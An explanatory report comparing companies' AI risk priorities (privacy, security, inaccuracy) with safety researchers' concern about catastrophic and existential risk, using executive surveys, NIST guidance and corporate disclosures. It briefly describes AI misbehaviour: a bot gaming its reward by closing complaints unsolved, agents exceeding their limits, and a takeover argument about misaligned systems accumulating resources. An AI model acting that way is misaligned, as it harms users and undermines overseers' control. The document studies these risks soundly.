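# Why companies put data privacy ahead of existential risk in their AI safety priorities

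## What companies and safety researchers mean by AI safety

"AI safety" usually means work to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but companies and researchers often have different harms in mind. For companies that use AI, the term tends to cover leaked data, cyberattacks, legal trouble and false answers. For many researchers, it covers the risk that a future AI system, or a person using one, will kill enormous numbers of people or take control of the future away from humans. Most companies that use AI spend their safety effort on the everyday harms and almost never mention catastrophe. People disagree about whether these priorities are right, partly because they mean different things by "AI safety".

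FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), which people from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other financial firms helped write, gives a good idea of what a bank's risk committee will want to know before the bank buys an AI assistant for its staff. The bank first rates the purchase from 1 to 3 on five counts: its intended use, how deeply the tool will reach into the business, whether it will handle confidential data, how its failure would affect operations, and how exposed the bank would be. The highest rating determines how long a questionnaire the vendor gets. The vendor of a research or teaching tool gets a short one, while the vendor of a tool that writes to customers gets the full set of questions, including those on data retention and log management. The questions cover data privacy and deletion, model training and validation, information security, technical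 integration, the vendor's own suppliers, and the law. Roughly, the committee is asking where the bank's prompts go, who can read them, how long the vendor keeps them, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Safety researchers who study the model behind an AI assistant start with different questions from companies. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys these questions, including whether the model can give instructions for making a dangerous chemical compound, whether it pursues goals of its own across a range of situations, and whether it could deceive the people who test it. Many researchers doubt that watching a model's behaviour can settle the last question, so they also study the computations inside it. Others work on how people could supervise a system that is better at the task than they are.

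The two sets of questions partly overlap, since both the bank and the researcher care how a model holds up when somebody tries to break it. But a vendor could satisfy the bank on every point and still leave the researcher's questions unanswered. A model with impeccable goals could also leak the bank's files if it ran on a badly protected server.

### The risks on the bank's list

Suppose an employee pastes a customer's loan file into the assistant and asks for a summary. Habits like this led some companies to ban chatbots after data leaks. If an intruder later copies the file from the vendor's servers, that is a data breach. If the vendor reuses the customer's details for a purpose the customer never agreed to, the customer has lost personal privacy, even though nobody broke in. The file may also contain the bank's formula for pricing loans, and if a competitor learns it, the bank has lost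 a trade secret. If the summary gives an income the customer never reported, that is a hallucination, a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Any of these may break a rule, which creates regulatory exposure, meaning the chance of a fine, an investigation or an order to stop.

The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines most of these terms. It lists data privacy and information security separately, puts the exposure of trade secrets under intellectual property, and uses "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". NIST explains that language models hallucinate because they predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, and a sentence can fit those patterns without being true. Many surveys of executives use the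 term "inaccuracy" for this risk.

Privacy and security are different, though surveys often merge them. NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* defines security as protecting information and systems against unauthorised activity, such as reading, altering, destroying or blocking access to data without permission. Privacy concerns the risks to individuals from the processing of data about them, from collection to disposal, even when that processing is authorised. The harms NIST (2020) considers are embarrassment or stigma, discrimination, economic loss and physical harm. Good security helps privacy because fewer people can get at the data, but it is not enough. For example, encryption that keeps out a thief does not prevent a vendor that holds the data lawfully from finding a new use for it.

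*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly et al., 2024), a survey of 1,000 organisations by Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, puts respect for privacy, data quality and cybersecurity into a single component. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats privacy and security separately. Executives who rank "privacy" first may therefore be thinking of customers' rights, protection from hackers, or the company's own secrets, which are not personal data.

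### The risks on the researcher's list

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as more than a million deaths. Studies use different thresholds, which matters when comparing their numbers. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover, in which case it would not be existential.

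An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the goals or values of its designers or users. Misalignment can cause harm of any size. A customer-service bot that closes complaints without solving them, because its makers rewarded it for closing complaints, is misaligned but only annoys customers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini trace through the literature the argument that misalignment could lead to disaster. It holds that as AI systems become more capable, they will carry out longer sequences of actions towards more distant goals, with less human supervision. Training may give them the wrong goals, either because the designers specified the reward badly or because the system learned a goal that matched the right one in training but differs from it in other situations. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so systems with very different aims might all try to accumulate them.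 Their aims would then conflict with human flourishing, and a capable enough system might win. Each step has critics, and experts' estimates of the probability of disaster vary enormously. Catastrophe could also happen without misalignment, if people used AI that does exactly what they want for bioterrorism, cyberterrorism or autonomous warfare.

The bank's list and the researcher's list overlap a little. The first of the twelve risks NIST lists is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the agency included only risks with existing evidence, and speculative risks from more advanced future systems "are not considered". NIST published the list in July 2024, when studies had found that chatbots helped a would-be biological attacker little more than a search engine did. Models have improved a great deal since, and NIST allowed for adding risks in later editions.

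### Who has to deal with which risk

A deployer is a company that uses AI in its own work or products without having built the underlying general-purpose model, such as the bank, a hospital or a shop with a chatbot. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose models. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice. Google is both a frontier developer and a deployer, and some companies modify models they did not build. Reuel and colleagues asked organisations whether they developed models, modified other companies' models or used them unmodified. A company that modifies another company's model is still a deployer, because it did not build the underlying model.

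The difference matters because developers and deployers control different things. A frontier developer can change how it trains a model, test it for dangerous abilities, or decide not to release it. A deployer can choose another vendor, keep sensitive files away from the assistant, limit what the assistant may do and check its output. However, it generally cannot transfer responsibility to the vendor. Guidelines that Singapore's central bank issued in October 2026 hold financial institutions accountable even for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells traced the draft guidelines partly to hallucinations, security vulnerabilities and infringements of personal data, roughly the same risks that the risk committee listed.

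Large companies use enterprise risk management to list their risks, score each by likelihood and impact, and assign each an owner. NIST likewise treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. A common method is to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. In a hypothetical example, a leak of customer data through an AI assistant might get a 4 for likelihood and a 3 for impact, for a score of 12. A global catastrophe from advanced AI might get a 1 and a 5, for a score of 5, and so rank below the leak.

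Part of that result comes from the scale, which stops at 5, so the failure of the bank and the deaths of a million people can receive the same impact score. Without that ceiling, a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a million deaths would count as an average of 100 deaths a year, which few people would rank below a data leak. "Impact" in such an exercise also tends to mean impact on the company. Ownership matters too, because the head of information security can own data leaks, but it is hard to say who at a bank would own the risk of human extinction.

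Listed companies in the United States must also disclose material risks in their 10-K, the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and investors' concerns are not always what matters most to the public. Bank supervisors use the term differently. In Singapore's guidelines, as TechNode Global describes them, the "risk materiality" of an AI tool depends on its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it.

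### How two vocabularies came to share a name

Companies usually use the label "responsible AI", which refers to their policies on privacy, security, accuracy, fairness and accountability. Responsible AI grew largely out of companies' earlier work on data protection, security and compliance, and still reflects it. FS-ISAC, for example, designed its questionnaire to supplement the programmes banks already use to vet suppliers. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, remains the regulation that organisations most often name as an influence on their responsible AI practices, with 60% citing it in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

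The term "AI safety" can have a broad meaning. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) used it for safety, security and the broader effects of AI on society, including the danger that autonomous weapons might accidentally escalate a conflict. Reuel and colleagues found that the term still has no universally accepted definition.

AI safety has had two meanings among researchers almost from the start. The field grew out of worry about advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential organisation in the field, argued that a system whose objectives fail to capture what people really want will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with those wishes. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that advanced systems could be dangerous in their own right. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues set much of the early technical agenda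 with a plainer definition, built around unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed real-world systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two meanings of AI safety. On the "Safety Conception", it includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On the "Catastrophic Conception", it is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems. A bank's risk committee that manages the everyday risks of its AI systems does AI safety only in the first, wider sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers often say they accept the wide meaning but work by the narrow one. They want the field to adopt the wide meaning in practice, because they see work on privacy or bias as continuous with work on alignment and think people should judge each project by the harm it might prevent. They also think the choice of meaning influences which researchers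 get funding and whom governments consult.

A separate term for the largest risks might have avoided some of the confusion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reserved "existential safety" for these risks, and warned that techniques that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. But "existential safety" did not replace "safety", which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) still uses for everything from immediate failures to existential dangers.

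Some researchers also focus on present harms, but for different reasons than companies do. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the field in 2023 as fractured between an "AI-Ethics community", which concentrated on immediate impacts, and an "AI-Safety community", which concentrated on existential threats. A biased lending model concerns a bank because it creates legal liability, while AI ethics researchers object to it because it is unjust, whether or not anyone sues.

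### The 2023 statement and the question it left

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Senior figures at some of the firms that sell AI to deployers had therefore publicly endorsed the view that AI might cause human extinction.

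The statement's organisers wanted to make the most severe AI risks easier to discuss. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about these risks. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks also mentioned immediate problems such as misinformation and malicious use, and the press release called it crucial to address harms that people already felt. But TechTarget, which writes for corporate technology buyers, reported the statement together with critics' objection that society should deal with existing AI bias instead.

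The sentence contained no instructions for companies that only use AI. The following February, FS-ISAC published its guide for banks, which had no heading for anything the signatories feared. In the same month, Reuel and colleagues began asking executives which AI risks were relevant to them. The list covered privacy, diversity, reliability, transparency, security, human interaction, environmental impact and accountability, but not catastrophe.

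Companies may be sensible to put data privacy ahead of existential risk, since a bank can prevent its own leaks but can do very little about how a laboratory trains a model. The order may also reflect poor incentives, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, which gives the company less reason to spend money on preventing it. It may also be partly a result of how researchers ask, since executives can't choose existential risk in a survey that doesn't list it. All three explanations could be true, and their relative importance may differ between a bank and a frontier developer whose own chief executive signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI.

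## What executives tell surveys about AI risk

In December 2025 and January 2026, the consultancy McKinsey asked people at about 500 organisations which AI risks were relevant to them and which they were actively working to reduce. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), all respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Stanford HAI, McKinsey's partner in the survey, published the answers for all fifteen risks alongside those from the previous wave in 2024. Neither wave includes responses from China.

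| Risk | Relevant, previous wave | Relevant, latest wave | Actively mitigating, latest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 44% |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 57% | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | not asked | 44% | 29% |
| Organisational reputation | 45% | 37% | 29% |
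| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Misuse of resources | not asked | 27% | 18% |
| Displacement of workers | 20% | 16% | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| National security | 11% | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Political stability | 7% | 4% | 3% |

Privacy ranks fourth, behind hallucination (listed as "inaccuracy"), hacking and legal risk. In the previous wave, it tied with inaccuracy for third. The share of companies actively protecting privacy slipped only from 46% to 44%, while the share addressing inaccuracy rose by 14 points, perhaps because more companies now rely on model output.

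It is not quite clear what counted as "relevant". Stanford HAI reports the share of respondents who considered each risk relevant, but McKinsey describes the same 74% and 72% as the shares who called inaccuracy and cybersecurity "highly relevant". The 54% for personal privacy is a fairly strong result if respondents were asked about highly relevant risks, but surprisingly low for these specialists if they were asked only about relevant ones. Respondents could also choose several risks, and the percentages in the latest wave add up to 541, so the average respondent chose more than five.

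The item closest to what safety researchers worry about is "autonomous or unintended actions", which McKinsey and Stanford HAI added in the latest wave. McKinsey means AI agents that take actions nobody intended, misuse their tools or exceed their limits. An agent that deletes the wrong customer records, for example, is a small, recoverable case of misalignment. Among respondents, 44% considered this kind of risk relevant, but only 29% were doing anything about it. That 15-point gap is the widest in the table. McKinsey says the gap is especially pronounced for intellectual property and privacy, but in Stanford HAI's figures those gaps are 11 and 10 points, smaller than those for autonomous actions and explainability.

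These gaps are only a rough guide to neglect. In the previous wave, 9% of organisations said they were mitigating risks to physical safety, while only 6% called physical safety relevant, so at least some companies must work on risks they don't consider relevant. The gap will also be small for a risk that is easy to mitigate. Most companies can quickly reduce inaccuracy by telling staff to check the output, but keeping an autonomous agent within its limits is harder.

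National security, physical safety and political stability are at the bottom of the table, and hardly anyone ticked them. These three risks would figure in most accounts of a catastrophe. But the question was about risks to the respondent's own organisation, and a retailer with a chatbot has no particular reason to think the chatbot threatens political stability. The retailer's managers could still be very worried about AI and political stability in general.

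Most of the respondents were also judging risks that had not yet hit them. Only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same as in the previous wave. That is about 40 organisations, which is a thin basis for the finding that companies have become less confident in how they handle incidents. (The share rating their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, a difference of perhaps four companies.)

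### When privacy comes first

Other surveys seem to rank privacy first, KPMG's most clearly. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) asked 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries what was influencing their AI strategy. The leading answer was "data security/privacy/risk concerns", which 33% called a great concern, compared with 24% for pressure to show value to investors or the board. In the American version, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 92% of 204 leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue named the same option.

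That option combines at least two different worries, and the word "risk" could cover nearly anything. A leader who cares only about ransomware would choose it, and so would one who cares only about customers' rights over their data. KPMG had listed the worries separately a year earlier, and privacy came third. In the *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) for the third quarter, 82% of American leaders named data quality as one of the greatest risks or barriers to their generative AI plans, 78% named cybersecurity and 62% named data privacy.

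One quarter earlier, in mid-2025, privacy had narrowly led the same list, with 69% against 68% for cybersecurity. So privacy can come first even when security is listed separately. But data quality jumped from 56% to 82% between those two quarters. It's hard to believe executives changed their minds that much in three months, and a swing of that size suggests small differences in these quarterly polls mean very little.

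The way KPMG counts the answers matters as much as the way it groups them. In the first quarter of 2026, 33% of leaders worldwide called the merged option a great concern. KPMG's press release for that quarter, *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), instead said that nearly three in four were "somewhat or greatly concerned". Cybersecurity Dive then reported that three-quarters of senior leaders were worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risk of AI tools. The article was consistent with the press release, but its figure included leaders who were only somewhat concerned.

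The format of the question can also change the whole ranking. *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026), by North Carolina State University and the consultancy Protiviti, asked 1,540 board members and executives to pick their three main priorities from 14 AI issues. "Risks related to data required for AI use and cybersecurity exposure" tied for first place with the difficulty of integrating AI into existing technology and work, at 31% each. Random picks would have given each issue about 21%, so the leading answers were ahead of chance, but not by a huge amount. Poor decisions due to misuse or inaccuracy, the nearest thing on this list to McKinsey's top risk, came seventh with 21%.

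Chief executives seem to put cybersecurity first. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on KPMG's survey of 400 heads of large American companies. Of these, 85% expected cybercrime and cyber insecurity to affect their organisation's prosperity over the next three years, more than expected the same of inflation or geopolitics. When KPMG asked why they were spending more on security, 78% mentioned targeted attacks and social engineering that use AI, and 73% mentioned data and privacy risks from their own AI agents. Much of what these executives fear from AI is its use by criminals, which would threaten their companies even if they never bought an AI product.

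| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they were asked | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey and Stanford HAI | People at about 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | Which of 15 AI risks are relevant | Inaccuracy, 74% |
| NC State and Protiviti | 1,540 board members and executives, September to October 2025 | Pick the top three of 14 AI issues for the next two to three years | Data and cybersecurity, and integration, 31% each |
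| KPMG, worldwide | 2,145 senior leaders, April to May 2026 | How far each factor influences AI strategy over six months | Data security, privacy and risk, 33% "great concern" |
| KPMG, United States | 204 leaders at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue, April to May 2026 | Factors influencing AI strategy over six months | Data security, privacy and risk, 92% |
| KPMG, US chief executives, in Lichtenberg | 400 chief executives of large companies, published October 2026 | Which risks will affect prosperity over three years | Cybersecurity, 85% |

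KPMG published a newer worldwide wave of its survey, covering 2,131 leaders. In *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security*, Sugue (2026) reports that 86% of organisations were adapting their cybersecurity to threats from AI. Among companies with established returns from AI, 71% made cyber and data security a priority in their AI budget, compared with 36% of those still experimenting. Companies may discover the security problems as they use AI more, or well-run companies may be better both at security and at making money from AI. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

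The surveys support a slightly weaker claim than "companies put privacy first". Some form of security ranks at or near the top in all of them, and privacy usually ranks somewhat lower when it is listed separately. The 2024 survey by Stanford and Accenture doesn't show which ranks higher, because it combined the two.

### "AI is our top risk"

AI has climbed quickly in rankings of business risks. In 2023 the insurance broker Aon ranked it 49th. By the third quarter of 2026, four of the top five risks in the research firm Gartner's quarterly report on emerging risks concerned AI. The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, because Aon ranked business risks in general and Gartner ranks emerging ones, which favors new technologies. But that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

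Gartner's list of top risks suggests that executives have not adopted safety researchers' view of AI. *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the ranking, which combines the answers of 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives. AI's ability to find software flaws, which attackers could exploit before security teams repair them, ranked first. Disruption to energy supplies from geopolitical conflict ranked second. "AI strategy miscalculation", which means betting the company's money or staff on benefits from AI that arrive late or turn out too small, ranked third. Losing customers to rivals that use AI better was fourth, and having a workforce that isn't ready for AI was fifth.

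So three of the four AI risks are about failing to profit from AI. Only the software flaws have much to do with safety in any sense. They overlap with what some researchers fear, because the ability to find such flaws could also help somebody attack a power grid. Gartner's respondents had ranked the software flaws first in the previous quarter too. In Gartner (2026), the analyst Kevin Mercado warned that AI was making flaws easier to find and that traditional risk management could not adapt fast enough. At the start of the year, respondents had ranked "information integrity risk" first, which is closer to the inaccuracy in McKinsey's survey. Gartner (2026) attributed it to the spread of decisions made with AI and to uncertainty about transparency rules.

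Other surveys also find a fear of falling behind. NC State and Protiviti found that 28% of executives put the inability to deploy AI at a competitive pace among their top three AI issues, only three points behind data and cybersecurity. It was the top concern among the smallest organisations, which the report describes as driven by "existential urgency", meaning urgency about the firm's own survival. Chief executives may also feel some of this urgency personally. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports that half of the 640 chief executives surveyed by Boston Consulting Group believed their job stability depended on getting AI right in 2026.

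Companies can call AI a serious risk for different reasons. One that fears a data leak has a reason to slow down and check, while one that fears its competitors has a reason to hurry and might skip some checks. A headline about AI as a top business risk therefore doesn't by itself show that companies want to be more careful. Pogorelec reports a separate Gartner survey of board members in which 64% said that organisations should take greater technology risk to deliver value to shareholders.

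### What the lists leave out

Neither global catastrophe nor human extinction appears among McKinsey's 15 risks, the 14 issues in the NC State survey, or the list that Stanford and Accenture used in 2024. These surveys therefore can't show whether executives rank existential risk high or low.

NC State and Protiviti's survey did not give executives the option of choosing existential risk. Its 14 options ranged from regulation to employee morale to what investors think of the company's AI strategy, and the most drastic was AI's disruptive effect on the business model. The report nevertheless concludes that executives' primary focus is "not on existential threats" but on organisational and operational risk, and later says that they put execution risks first and existential risks second.

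The same survey also asked executives about the next ten years, but the 12 themes for that question came from the strategic and operational risks on the short-term list. Executives therefore chose from much the same worries as in the two-year question, though a longer horizon might have brought up larger dangers. Customers and competition came first with 42%, followed by security and privacy with 40% and AI deployments with 39%.

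If McKinsey added "human extinction" as a sixteenth risk, probably few respondents would call it relevant to their organisation. Only 12% said national security was relevant and only 7% said physical safety was, and it would be odd for many more to say so of extinction. This is a guess, though, and the wording would matter a great deal. Many more respondents might choose "a catastrophic failure of AI systems that many companies depend on", since that would also do ordinary damage to their company's business.

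The firms that write these lists also have services to sell. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* ends with a page on how KPMG can help clients, including by building governance, security and responsible AI into their plans. Tim Walsh, head of KPMG in the United States, told Lichtenberg that the cyber risk in companies' decades-old systems was "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. McKinsey rates its respondents on its own scale of maturity in responsible AI, and reports that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI score higher and are far more likely to see large benefits from AI. It concludes that such spending creates value, but company size could explain a good part of the result, because large companies spend more on nearly everything. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend at least $25 million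 on responsible AI, while most of those with less than $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million.

The numbers may still be accurate, since a consultancy gains from worry about both hallucinations and hackers and has no strong reason to favour one over the other. Its commercial interest probably has more effect on which risks the survey lists. A consultancy can sell a bank a review of its data security, but it's hard to see what it could sell the bank to protect against extinction. If KPMG, McKinsey and Protiviti all find that companies worry about problems consultants can fix, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because surveys with the same commercial interest behind them aren't fully independent.

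### The polls that did ask about extinction

At least two polls have asked executives directly about existential risk from AI. The better known took place at the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Egan reported for CNN, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, that 42% of the chief executives surveyed said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor who ran the poll, called the result "pretty dark and alarming". There were 119 respondents, according to OODA Loop, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Most of the companies named in the news reports were not AI laboratories, so this was largely a poll of companies that deploy AI.

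Futurism reports that 34% of the 119 chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years and another 8% within five, while 58% said it would not happen and they were not worried. On a separate question, 42% said the risk was overblown. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% were not worried but didn't call the risk overblown.

The 42% of chief executives in this poll who said AI could destroy humanity may have had very different probabilities in mind. An executive who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully give that answer, and so could one who put it at one in two. The figure therefore shows that many executives did not dismiss the idea, but it should not be compared with experts' numerical estimates of the probability.

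Gartner asked more carefully in a poll of 114 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's technology. Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears* is undated, but it quotes the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, so the poll must be later than that. Gartner defined an existential threat as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or limit its potential, which is close to how researchers use the term. It then asked respondents how concerned they personally were that AI was such a threat. About 72% were slightly or moderately concerned and 19% were not concerned at all, which leaves about 9% who were more concerned.

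About four in five of the officers were at least slightly concerned that AI might end or permanently limit intelligent life. Gartner's summary was that few of them worry about AI as an existential threat, which is fair if "worry" means strong concern, but the same chart could have supported a much more frightening headline. Gartner also merged "slight" with "moderate" concern. Knowing how many officers were moderately concerned would help most in choosing between the two headlines, because a moderate concern about extinction is quite a large concern.

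The other answers show the same mix of unease and calm. Nine in ten respondents had some worry about losing control of more advanced AI systems, though half of all respondents were only slightly worried. Most (69%) expected AI to have a positive influence on humanity in their lifetime, and 11% expected a negative one. These views are compatible, since someone can expect a technology to do a lot of good and still think it carries a small chance of disaster.

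When Gartner asked the officers to describe their fears in their own words, the published comments were mostly about people misusing AI. One healthcare executive feared its use as a weapon for financial, political and social ends, and a construction executive feared what corrupt governments would do with it. A third respondent worried that society would fail to regulate AI and then be unable to control it. A manufacturing executive used the word "extinction" to refer to jobs. Because Gartner chose which comments to publish, they don't show how common each fear was, but they do show that some executives raise dangers well outside the usual corporate list when asked an open-ended question.

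Both polls are small, and neither used a random sample. Even random samples of this size would have a margin of error of about nine points. The Yale summit was invitation-only (Fortune, 2023), and Gartner published its poll on a site for its own community of technology professionals. The Yale poll is also more than three years old. Since then, AI has become far more capable and chief executives have had far more experience with it, so their views could have shifted in either direction.

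### A person's view and a company's agenda

Gartner also showed the chief information officers the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and 67% agreed completely or somewhat, while 20% disagreed. This suggests that corporate technology chiefs don't generally find the subject ridiculous, although it is easy to agree with a statement in a poll, especially when famous scientists have signed it.

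Gartner's results are much easier to reconcile with the corporate surveys because the questions differed. Gartner asked officers what they personally feared and what the world should do, while NC State and Protiviti asked for "your organization's most significant priorities" over the next two to three years. A chief information officer could sincerely tell Gartner that extinction risk deserves global attention and tell NC State that the company's priorities are data security and staff training. Similarly, the officer presumably thinks preventing nuclear war should be a global priority, even though the company has no budget for it.

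Nobody was asked both questions in any of these surveys, so the results can't show how many executives hold both views. But many probably do. If two-thirds of technology chiefs in general support the extinction statement, then some of the people who named inaccuracy and cybersecurity in McKinsey's survey probably support it too.

The AI priorities that companies report in surveys also depend partly on which executives respond. In the NC State survey, 42% of chief audit executives put weak governance and accountability among their top three AI issues, compared with 17% of board members. Heads of human resources were the most likely to name falling morale and resistance to change, though there were only 24 of them. Chief financial officers put competitive pace first and uncertain returns second. Concerns did not always match job titles, however. Data and cybersecurity was chosen by 32% of heads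 of information security, barely above the average of 31%, and by 40% of chief risk officers. None of the jobs in the survey includes responsibility for humanity's survival, which may matter when interpreting how executives rank AI risks.

The way companies record risks may widen the gap between what executives privately think and what their companies officially prioritise. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders, which Pogorelec also reports, 54% said their organisation's risk register listed AI both as a separate entry and within other entries. The share that listed it only as a separate entry fell from 36% in 2024 to 23%. A company can record AI-related leaks or faulty suppliers under entries it already has, but none of those entries fits a chief information officer's moderate concern about extinction.

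## What companies disclose, compared with what risk experts fear

Because outsiders can't read companies' risk registers, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used annual reports and published AI policies to record which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledged. Of the largest 100, 26 acknowledged that AI might compromise privacy, and two acknowledged misalignment. The researchers, from the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, had earlier asked 272 experts on AI risk how much harm the same risks might do, so the two studies can be compared.

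### What 200 companies acknowledge

The sample consists of the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Saeri and colleagues searched each company's website, fetched its latest annual report and used AI agents to look for documents they had missed. A human reviewer went through almost 14,000 search results, and the final collection had 539 documents. About two-fifths were annual reports, and most of the rest were sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and corporate policies.

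A language model then matched the passages about AI to 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 74 earlier lists of AI risks. Human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. A company got credit for a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't call the risk serious or say what it was doing about it.

Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies, including Berkshire Hathaway and McDonald's, acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The average company in that group acknowledged about three. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%).

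The table gives ten of the 24 risks. Its last column comes from the survey of experts.

| Risk | Acknowledged by the largest 100 companies | Acknowledged by the 13 general-purpose developers among them | Experts' likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 46% | 35.8% |
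| Loss of privacy | 26% | 69% | 44.0% |
| False information | 16% | 46% | 51.9% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 69% | 44.3% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% | 53.9% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 15% | 39.3% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | 49.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% | 53.4% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that would let an AI system cause mass harm, such as the ability to design weapons, deceive people or copy itself. "Power centralisation" means that whoever controls advanced AI accumulates too much power. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

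The weapons and cyberattacks category covers everything from simple malware to biological weapons, so the 35% figure isn't strong evidence that many companies worry about catastrophe. PepsiCo, for example, warns in its annual report that generative AI could help attackers write new malware, and T-Mobile US expects attackers to use AI to evade detection. Both are ordinary information security concerns. Microsoft comes closer to the researchers' concerns when it describes a model that could help somebody mount destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. The study doesn't show how many of the 35 companies were concerned about anything like that.

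The privacy category is also mixed, since it includes leaks of confidential intellectual property. Blackstone, the investment firm, warns that someone might type confidential information into an AI tool and that competitors might then obtain it, which is partly a worry about trade secrets.

Discrimination's first place is a little surprising, because only 30% of respondents in McKinsey's survey called equity and fairness relevant to their organisation, which put it ninth of 15 risks. One likely reason is that companies write their AI principles for customers, regulators and critics, and nearly always promise fairness in them. The researchers' search terms may also have contributed. One of their two website searches used words such as "bias", "ethics" and "security", but not "safety" or "catastrophe". The other used "framework", which should have caught most developers' safety frameworks,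 so the search terms probably can't explain a gap as wide as 41% to 2%.

Small gaps are less reliable than large ones. On a test set of 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another, but the coders often disagreed about whether a passage acknowledged a risk at all. A few borderline decisions could easily account for the difference between fraud at 29% and privacy at 26%.

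None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power centralisation. This is not very surprising, because the companies best placed to discuss it are the ones that would gain the power. A chip maker, for example, is unlikely to say that it has too much power. The publisher Wolters Kluwer, which buys and sells AI tools, was the only company in the whole sample to acknowledge competitive dynamics. It said that some vendors might cut corners to stay competitive.

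### What the experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The largest group worked at universities, and nine experts worked at frontier AI companies.

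For each risk, experts estimated the harm it would cause in the five years to September 2030 by distributing 100 points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of that level of harm. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no further precautions specific to AI, and in "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

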